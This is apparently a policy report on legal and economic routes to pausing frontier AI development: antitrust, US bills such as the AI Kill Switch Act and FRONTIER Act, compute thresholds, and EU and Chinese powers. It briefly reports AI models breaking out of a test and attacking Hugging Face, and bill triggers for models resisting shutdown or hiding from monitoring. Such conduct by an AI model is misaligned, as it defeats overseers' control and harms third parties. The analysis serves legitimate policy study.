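Lower revenue would hurt more because so much of Anthropic's spending is fixed. In the same filing, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. It will owe much of that money whether or not it trains a new model. A $4 billion shortfall would be about seven times its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. The company could use some of the idle chips to serve customers or do safety research. But a pause with no end date might still leave it unable to pay its suppliers, and a government that ordered one would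 have to plan for that.

Since November 19 Anthropic has also had public shareholders. They have less legal power to prevent a pause than people often assume, because American courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed business decision in good faith. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation and lacks that extra protection. Any listed company can get into legal trouble for hiding a costly pause from investors, but Anthropic disclosed its delay before the shares went on sale.

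Investors can still sell their shares in response to a delay, but Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it, so the rise does not prove that investors liked the delay, though it does suggest that six weeks did not frighten them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the company's setbacks in launching models "costly delays".

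### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

A company can slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law, but competitors that agree to slow down together risk violating Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors simply agree to produce less or charge more, courts treat the agreement as illegal without examining its effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it.

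A pacing agreement would limit how fast rivals improve their products, and a plaintiff could call that a restriction of output. The developers would reply that they were setting a safety standard, which courts usually treat more leniently. But even under the rule of reason, a court might not consider their best argument, that the AI race is too dangerous, because it is much like one the Supreme Court rejected in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). In that case, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for the public and left that question to Congress.

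The Justice Department has also sued companies for allegedly agreeing to slow research. In 1969 it accused the four largest American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled and agreed not to do so in the future. AI developers who agreed to a pause would want to protect the public, whereas the carmakers' alleged delay harmed it, but both would be agreements between rivals not to compete in research.

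Private encouragement from the White House would not protect such an agreement from antitrust lawsuits. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had set out a formal way to get immunity. So five developers could still be sued for agreeing to stop training, even if officials had asked them to stop, the way they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

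Companies may still lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The Supreme Court protected this in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). A developer that stops because a valid law requires it has not made an agreement with anyone, so a legally required pause avoids the antitrust problem that a voluntary joint pause creates.

#### The available shelters

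The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, protects some joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Two developers could probably use the Act to build a shared safety test. But Congress excluded most agreements that restrict the partners' other research. An agreement to hold back each company's own training runs is such a restriction, so the Act protects it far less than joint safety work.

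Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the permanent provision on voluntary agreements, fits better. The president must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence. Companies then negotiate under official supervision, and the attorney general, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the agreement's purpose. Companies that carry out the agreement in good faith get a defence against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in August 2020 to let competing suppliers coordinate on medical equipment during the pandemic.

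Because the Act counts protecting critical infrastructure as national defence, a president could plausibly use section 708 for a pause aimed at models that can attack power grids or banks. This would be the quickest existing route to a lawful joint pause. But no company has to take part, and Trump, who has rejected a slowdown, would have to support the agreement.

Antitrust agencies could also give guidance without a new law. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. In 2014 the department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information should not raise antitrust concerns. They could easily write a similar statement about AI incidents. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which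 left lawyers with less to rely on. Guidance also does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

#### The subscribers' lawsuit

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI six days after Amodei's September essay. The Associated Press reported that they accused the companies of making an illegal agreement, based on their leaders' public support for slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

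The antitrust case looks weak on the public evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Altman adopted Amodei's evaluators, but evaluators do not limit what a company trains, and Musk predicted that research would not slow at all. Anthropic's delay in November was its own decision. But a losing defendant pays triple damages, so even a weak suit gives company lawyers good reason to keep executives from meeting.

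Amodei and Altman could both be right about the waiver. Companies can share security findings at little legal risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic need no permission to invite evaluators. They would, however, need legal protection before agreeing on a limit on training. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies.

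### Whether pacing protects the leaders

Well before the pacing essays, critics had accused Anthropic of using safety to hold back competitors. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) reports that David Sacks accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere.

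A company can sincerely believe in a rule and still profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself while Anthropic is ahead. If every company stopped improving its models on the same day, the leader would keep its lead. Companies could also choose a metric that favors them. OpenAI wants to base thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Diario TI notes that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

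Anthropic's defenders can answer that it slowed down when its rivals did not. Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. A limit that applies only above a high capability threshold would also restrict the leaders first and give everyone behind them time to catch up.

So the charge is stronger against some kinds of pacing than others. An agreement that froze each company at its current level would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition, and antitrust officials would be right to distrust it. They should worry less about an agreement that set the same limit for every company, with outsiders measuring and smaller developers free to reach that limit.

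### What a government could offer for a pause

Amodei's waiver would cost the Treasury nothing, but by itself it would only let companies talk. In the first payoff table, A and B could discuss the joint pause and each would still gain by breaking it. Antitrust protection would help more if it let companies sign a binding contract with penalties for resuming early. Under current law, a court might treat such a contract as an illegal restraint of trade and refuse to enforce it.

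Liability limits would be worth more to a developer, because they could save it from ruinous claims after a disaster. Congress capped nuclear operators' liability for similar reasons. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding AI developers from some civil suits if they published technical information about their models, though they would not have had to stop anything. A government could offer the same kind of shield to developers that pause. But Amodei opposes weakening liability, and thezvi quotes him as writing that even companies that comply with AI legislation should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. He has a point, since a developer that expects to pay for accidents has more reason to pause.

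Government contracts are probably too small to get AI companies to slow down much. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement came to at most about $25 million a quarter, around 0.15% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A contract could still matter to a smaller developer, or to a large one that wanted the security clearance and prestige that come with it.

Direct payment seems to have no prominent advocate because it would be so expensive. The $4 billion shortfall in the example above is nearly a third of what Congress has appropriated for the whole Defense Production Act since fiscal year 2020, and it covers only one company for one quarter. A reward also costs more than a fine with the same effect, because the government has to keep paying the reward as long as the companies comply, while nobody has to pay a fine that works. In the first table, the government would have to pay A and B more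 than 2 each to make pausing the better choice.

Under the Conservation Reserve Program, the US Agriculture Department pays farmers an annual rent to take land out of production, usually for 10 to 15 years. Inspectors can check that the land isn't being farmed, and the department can use local rents to estimate what the farmer is giving up. A training run that never took place has no comparable price, and a developer could announce a bigger run to claim more compensation for cancelling it.

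The government might do better to rent the chips that a pause leaves idle and use them for safety testing. It would pay a market price for something it can inspect, and the rent would help the developer cover the fixed computing bills that make a long pause hard to afford. The developer could still lose ground to any competitor that kept training, so the government would have to make the same offer to all of them or combine it with a rule.

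## Laws and bills that would let American authorities stop a model

A rule that binds every American developer would normally have to come from Congress. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but neither state's laws let officials halt training or release. Several federal bills would create that power, but Congress had not passed any of them by early December 2026.

### What California and New York require

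California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They usually have 15 days to tell the state about a serious safety incident. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

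The California and New York legislatures had both earlier passed stronger bills. In 2024 California's legislature approved SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's original RAISE Act would also have banned unsafe releases, but legislators dropped the ban to get Governor Kathy Hochul's signature.

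SB 53 could still support a pause indirectly. If a developer's published plan includes a promise to stop training at a certain level of danger, breaking that promise violates the law. But developers write these plans themselves and can leave such promises out. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps a separate safety policy. The fine is also tiny for a company of Anthropic's size, which takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

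Even these state laws may not last, because some Republicans and AI companies want federal law to override them (preemption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal them. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (July 2026) reported that lawmakers still had not agreed on a federal framework.

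The most serious attempt at a federal AI law comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised its safety provisions, but many AI safety groups opposed it because it would override state law. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would override state law on fewer subjects but with no end date. States could not require a licence to train a model or impose their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill does not clearly stop a state from letting an official shut down a model in an emergency, although a developer would probably argue that it does.

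### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, have proposed the broadest halt to AI development. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Several employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill.

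Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early that month, included any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor might argue that models already on sale meet that definition. The bill they introduced on September 23 covered only systems that exceed human abilities in most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

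A different clause would affect companies first. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, and that deployment includes internal use. One of these traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research. If they are right, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to stop using their current best models, and perhaps delete them, as well as postpone the next training run.

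People who violated Senator Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI, even through recklessness, could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would force it to dissolve permanently, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Because the ban would apply automatically, no official would have to issue an order that a company could appeal. A developer would probably challenge the law itself or fight any charges the government brought.

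### Two bills for emergency shutdowns

Two more modest bills would let a cabinet secretary stop a particular model in an emergency. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. The text of the other, the FRONTIER Act, is dated July 22.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
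|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Something has already gone wrong outside testing: a model resisted shutdown, hid something from monitoring, escaped control, or unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A present or impending risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
| **Who decides** | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
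| **What can stop** | Running the model, and users' access to it | Development, deployment or internal use |
| **How long** | No set limit | 45 days at first, then 90 days at a time |
| **Penalty for disobeying** | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |
| **Appeal** | To the secretary within 48 hours; to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days | To the secretary within 10 days; to a federal court in Washington after a final order |

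The Kill Switch Act would be a poor tool for a pause. It applies to companies that offer a model to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, so a model that a company kept for its own use would be exempt. Read literally, the bill would also exempt a model released this year, because it would have earned nothing the year before. The Department of Homeland Security could widen these definitions by rule, but the actions listed in the bill all concern running a model, so the department would have little basis for stopping a training run.

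The bill also might not cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the bill to that attack, but the bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and OpenAI's models broke out during a test. The government could argue that the test ended once the models left their controlled environment, and a court might agree, but it would be easier to fix the wording. Lieu's text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, so the drafters may not have had such a case in mind. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

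The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to a power to pause because it covers training, internal use and release. The process would go as follows:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
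3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. To continue the stop, the secretary must by then have made a full written finding and issued a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The secretary can renew the final order for another 90 days, as many times as needed, but must make a new finding each time.

So a first stop could last 135 days before Commerce had to justify it again. Until there is a final order, the developer can bring only a constitutional claim in court. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this process it would have ended before a judge could ask whether the evidence supported it.

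The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by making small changes and renaming the model. But the danger has to be imminent. That requirement would fit a case where a model was found to be helping someone build a weapon much better than it fits the main argument for slowing AI research, which is that a series of individually tolerable models may lead to one nobody can control.

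Another clause would make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from some of the improvised pressure they faced in 2026. But officials could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. In his June letter, Lutnick cited foreign military-intelligence users, and a future secretary could do the same.

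The daily fines in both bills are small compared with the largest companies' revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averages about $185 million a day, so the company could defy a Homeland Security order, pay the maximum fine of $20 million a day and keep nearly nine-tenths of its revenue. Executives would take the prison terms in the FRONTIER Act more seriously.

### Testing rules and Amodei's principles

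Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in September 2025. Their bill, S. 2938, would require developers of advanced AI to take part in an evaluation programme run by the Energy Department, according to the text on congress.wiki. A developer that released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. But developers would only have to cooperate and hand over information, so one that did both could still release a model that tested badly. Developers could also continue training their models throughout the evaluation.

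Amodei's November essay contains five principles for a stronger law, which Common Dreams summarises:

- Developers must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent experts test models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Every company must admit the outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September.
- Developers may have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.
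- Developers must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

In June Amodei asked for government power over releases. The November principles go further, because a developer that failed an assessment or missed a threshold might also have to hold back training. None of the four bills in Congress contains anything like the waiting period. OpenAI wanted much less in June. According to Transformer, it accepted compulsory government testing of the most capable models but said the testers should not be able to "approve or block deployments".

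Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company has so far supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. According to Common Dreams, that draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and publicly asking whether Anthropic supports it. That is a fair test because Amodei has said passing such a law will be one of his top priorities.

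### How a training ban could be enforced

Lawmakers usually define the models they want to regulate by how much computation went into training them. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, as President Biden's reporting order did in 2023. A training run of that size is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days (2.9 million chip-days), or fewer chips if they were newer models.

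As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models below a fixed threshold. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given level of ability every eight months. Two years later, a developer could match the 10^26 model with an eighth of the computation, about 3,600 chips for 100 days, and would not have to tell anyone. Developers now mostly use such savings to train better models, so the leading models stay well above the threshold. A ban on large runs would give developers a strong reason to stay below it. A regulator would need to lower the threshold over time, but the FRONTIER Act allows officials only to raise it.

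Developers could also break the work into smaller pieces. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by counting the computation from later rounds of training towards a model's total. It does not mention the computation that other AI systems use to write training data or search for better algorithms, which may be a growing part of how models improve.

The government could require cloud companies and data-centre owners to report anyone who uses a large number of chips for weeks. These companies know how many chips a customer rents, but often don't know whether the customer is using them for training. Google and SpaceX, which train models in their own data centres, would have to report themselves.

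In March 2026 Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. New York's legislature passed a bill in June for a one-year moratorium in that state, according to Transformer. Inspectors could enforce such a rule with little technical knowledge, because construction is relatively easy to see. But developers could keep training models in the data centres they already have, so a moratorium would limit growth without stopping training already under way.

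Someone has to look inside a company to find out what its chips are doing. The FRONTIER Act would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed auditor, who could see internal records and systems and interview staff. The auditor would report at least every six months and would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the developer would choose and pay the auditor, the developer might look for a lenient one. The department could revoke the licence of an auditor that approved unsafe models, though perhaps only after something had gone wrong.

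In June a Trahan aide told Transformer that companies would have to do whatever their auditor considered necessary. Under the weaker July text, a developer would have to respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations, and the auditor would then say whether the response was adequate. The Commerce Department would decide by regulation when a developer must make a correction. thezvi, who supports audits, worries that a company could meet almost any risk-reporting requirement on paper.

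Inspectors would have particular trouble with Amodei's waiting period. They could check the logs to see who used a new model and for what. But safety research often helps make models more capable too, so someone would have to decide which work was allowed. A company could also release many small upgrades and argue that none was powerful enough to trigger the waiting period.

Employees may be the best source of information about a secret training run, because so many of them would know. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report an incident confidentially, but would not itself protect them from being fired. Staff who own valuable shares have a reason to keep quiet, and as AI agents take over more of the work, fewer people may know enough to report a violation. Still, although a much smaller run would be far easier to hide, a developer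 hiding a very large one would have to fool its staff, its auditor and probably its cloud provider for several months, which seems difficult.

### Objections to a legal stop

Critics object that nobody can say in advance which systems a ban covers. Reason cites the clause about "greatly" accelerating AI research. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research. An executive could go to prison depending on whether doubling counts as "greatly." American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so the sponsors have both legal and practical reasons to clarify the wording.

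Casar suggested a "skinny bill" in November that would ban only recursive self-improvement. It might attract more votes, but its drafters would still face the difficulty of defining that term, which the current bill uses once without a definition. It might be better for Congress to set the aim and have a regulator publish specific tests before any criminal penalty applied. That would take longer, and developers would lobby over every test.

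A second worry is that the companies would end up controlling their regulator, partly through lobbying. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet judge reliably how dangerous a future model will be. If so, approving models one at a time could let companies carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. Their argument favours a general halt, which requires no judgement about individual models. Testing can still catch some dangerous models, though, even if it misses others.

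Blaze Media's *Bern notice* accepts that the dangers deserve to be taken seriously but warns that a cabinet department with power over every advanced model would become politicised. The administration's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes this fear reasonable. The FRONTIER Act would make it harder to punish a disfavoured company by requiring written findings, public final orders and notice to Congress within three days. These rules would not stop a secretary from ignoring a danger at a favoured company.

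The most politically powerful objection is that China would overtake the United States. In April, the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* raised this objection to the data-centre moratorium, arguing that China has no intention of slowing down. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, takes the risks of AI seriously and wants a federal AI agency. He opposes a permanent ban by one country but is open to a temporary pause, possibly lasting years. Sanders and Casar reply that their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence.

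thezvi and Amodei both think the American lead is big enough to allow for reasonable precautions, and that Washington can slow China further by tightening controls on chips. This is a good answer for a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would use up only part of that lead. It is not much of an answer for an open-ended ban, which would depend on an international agreement that does not exist.

### Congress after the 2026 elections

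Every bill described here will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it becomes law first. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that lapse, but the next Congress will be more favourable because Democrats won both houses in November. House Democrats had opposed the Obernolte–Trahan draft partly to avoid handing Republicans a success before the elections, Transformer reported, and that motive no longer applies. Republicans were also among the 10 House members who asked their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

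President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. He told the UN in September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" and would not rein it in. He seemed to be using the word as a new name for AI in general, but he is still very unlikely to sign a bill to pause its development. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and Democrats do not have that many seats. Congress did override Trump's veto of the annual defence bill in January 2021, when members of both parties considered it too important to lose. Sponsors might therefore have the best chance if they attach a narrow AI provision to a similarly important bill.

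An emergency shutdown power has the best chance of becoming law. Trump's officials have already taken two models offline, and a statute would give them firmer legal ground for doing it again. They might still resist the FRONTIER Act because it would limit their other options. A general pause on training seems very unlikely to pass before Trump leaves office in January 2029, unless a disaster changes many Republicans' minds.

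Emergency bills such as the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act would let the administration stop a model but wouldn't require it to. Both say that a secretary, who works for the president, "may" issue an order. Only the Sanders–Casar bill would halt development without waiting for the administration to act, which is one reason its supporters prefer a ban.

### Asking a court for a halt

Existing law also lets a judge order a company to stop doing something harmful. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that the company had knowingly caused harm in its "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race", Transformer reported. A court that found a product harmful could order changes to it. Getting an order against the development of future models would be much harder, because the person suing has to show a real and likely injury.

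Two men tried something similar in 2008, when they asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt American participation in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They lost, and in 2010 an appeals court held that their fear was too speculative to support a lawsuit. People suing an AI developer would have better evidence, including real break-ins and the companies' own warnings. Hugging Face could cite an attack on its own computers. But a judge would probably respond to that attack by ordering safer testing and letting training continue.

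Courts have been more willing to stop risky research when officials skipped a required step. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the University of California's outdoor test of genetically engineered bacteria because the National Institutes of Health had approved it without an adequate environmental review, and an appeals court upheld the ban. AI developers need no federal approval to train a model, so opponents have no comparable decision to challenge, though a licensing law would create one.

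A law that gave an agency only emergency powers could help AI companies defeat some lawsuits meant to stop a model. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked a court to limit greenhouse gas emissions from five power companies, calling the emissions a public nuisance under federal common law, which federal judges develop themselves. The Supreme Court refused because Congress had given that decision to the Environmental Protection Agency, whether or not the agency had acted yet. If Congress gave the Commerce Secretary power over dangerous models, AI companies could make the same argument against a similar suit, even if the secretary never used the power.

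## Powers over AI developers in the European Union and China

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make a developer take a general-purpose AI model off the European market. Congress is still debating a similar power. China has no law written for halting frontier AI, but its government can stop a private company very quickly. In 2020 it halted a record share sale by the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. American opponents of a pause argue that slowing down would only help Chinese developers catch up.

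### What the AI Act allows

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. These developers must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

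The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. The Commission's official text of the law sets out an escalating series of powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*:

1. The Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to check that a developer is complying.
2. If that is not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model or have independent experts do so. It can demand access to the model, including source code.
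3. The Commission can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses this last kind of request. It does not need a court's approval to make the request, and Article 93 sets no limit on how long a model may stay off the market. A developer can sue in the EU's courts, but the measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. On paper, the Commission could remove a model about as fast as Lutnick did in June and keep it off the market for longer.

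The European Commission plans to start with informal compliance talks, which its guidance calls "a first tool of choice", and to use its formal powers only where those talks fall short. If a developer offers during formal talks to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

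The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Because the cap is based on the previous year, it is much lower relative to current revenue for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. The growth rates in Anthropic's securities filing imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (17 ÷ 1.47 ÷ 2.44). If revenue rose throughout 2025, that year's total was below $19 billion, and a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $570 million, which is roughly three days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The cap will be several times higher in 2027, but for now losing its European customers would probably hurt the company more than a fine.

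The EU has since postponed other parts of the AI Act. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's text of July 27, 2026, which marks the Omnibus changes, shows none in Articles 91 to 93.

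### What the Commission has done so far

By early December 2026 the Commission had only asked for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

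In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins over the summer. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission had their replies by November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

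Formal proceedings can take years. The Commission opened a case against the social network X under a different digital law in December 2023 and first fined it in December 2025. The AI Office is also understaffed. Christoph cites a report recommending that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and describes the current team for the riskiest models as small.

### Whether Europe can affect training in America

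The Commission's powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out. But they concern what the company sells in Europe. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run, inside or outside the EU.

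The planned investigations could show how far that exemption goes. A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. KultureGeek cites Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce risks arising from development as well as from use. The exemption and Article 55 are hard to reconcile for a model that nobody has yet sold. The Commission's case would be stronger if the developer later offered the same model in Europe.

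According to the European Commission, developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it should at least hear about some training early. Like the reports that President Biden required in 2023, this notification does not make a developer wait for permission.

European privacy regulators have come closer to interrupting training. In June 2024 Ireland's regulator asked Meta to postpone training its AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta waited almost a year. In August 2024 the same regulator took X to court, and X agreed to stop training its Grok model on some Europeans' posts. Both companies lost a source of data but kept training on everything else. In March 2023 Italy's regulator acted against a finished product, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four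 weeks while it made changes, and the service continued elsewhere.

A settlement is probably Europe's most promising way to influence American training. A developer that risked losing the European market for its current model might offer to contain its tests better, or even to delay its next training run, and the Commission could then hold it to that promise. A developer would probably accept a modest safety measure, but it might leave Europe rather than accept a six-month halt. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about regulation.

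Such a large demand would also anger the US government. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, as Bloomberg notes. In August 2025 he threatened countries that have such laws with tariffs and limits on chip exports.

### How Beijing directs private companies

In China, a company needs the state's cooperation to launch a chatbot. If a public generative AI service could influence opinion, rules from 2023 require the company to assess the service's security and file it with the cyberspace regulator. By the end of February 2026, 796 services had completed the process, according to Digital Policy Alert. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* reports that the process usually takes two to five months. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the regulator can take down a service that skips it.

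This filing requirement is close to preclearance, and the Chinese government could pause new releases by ceasing to process filings. It did something similar to video games between July 2021 and April 2022, when regulators approved no new titles. Studios could still develop games and sell old ones, but some small studios could not survive that long without a new product.

A freeze on AI filings would have a similar gap. ChinaTalk explains that officials designed the filing register to protect social stability, so it leaves out companies' internal use of AI, research that never reaches the public, and services abroad. It usually does not show new versions of a model either.

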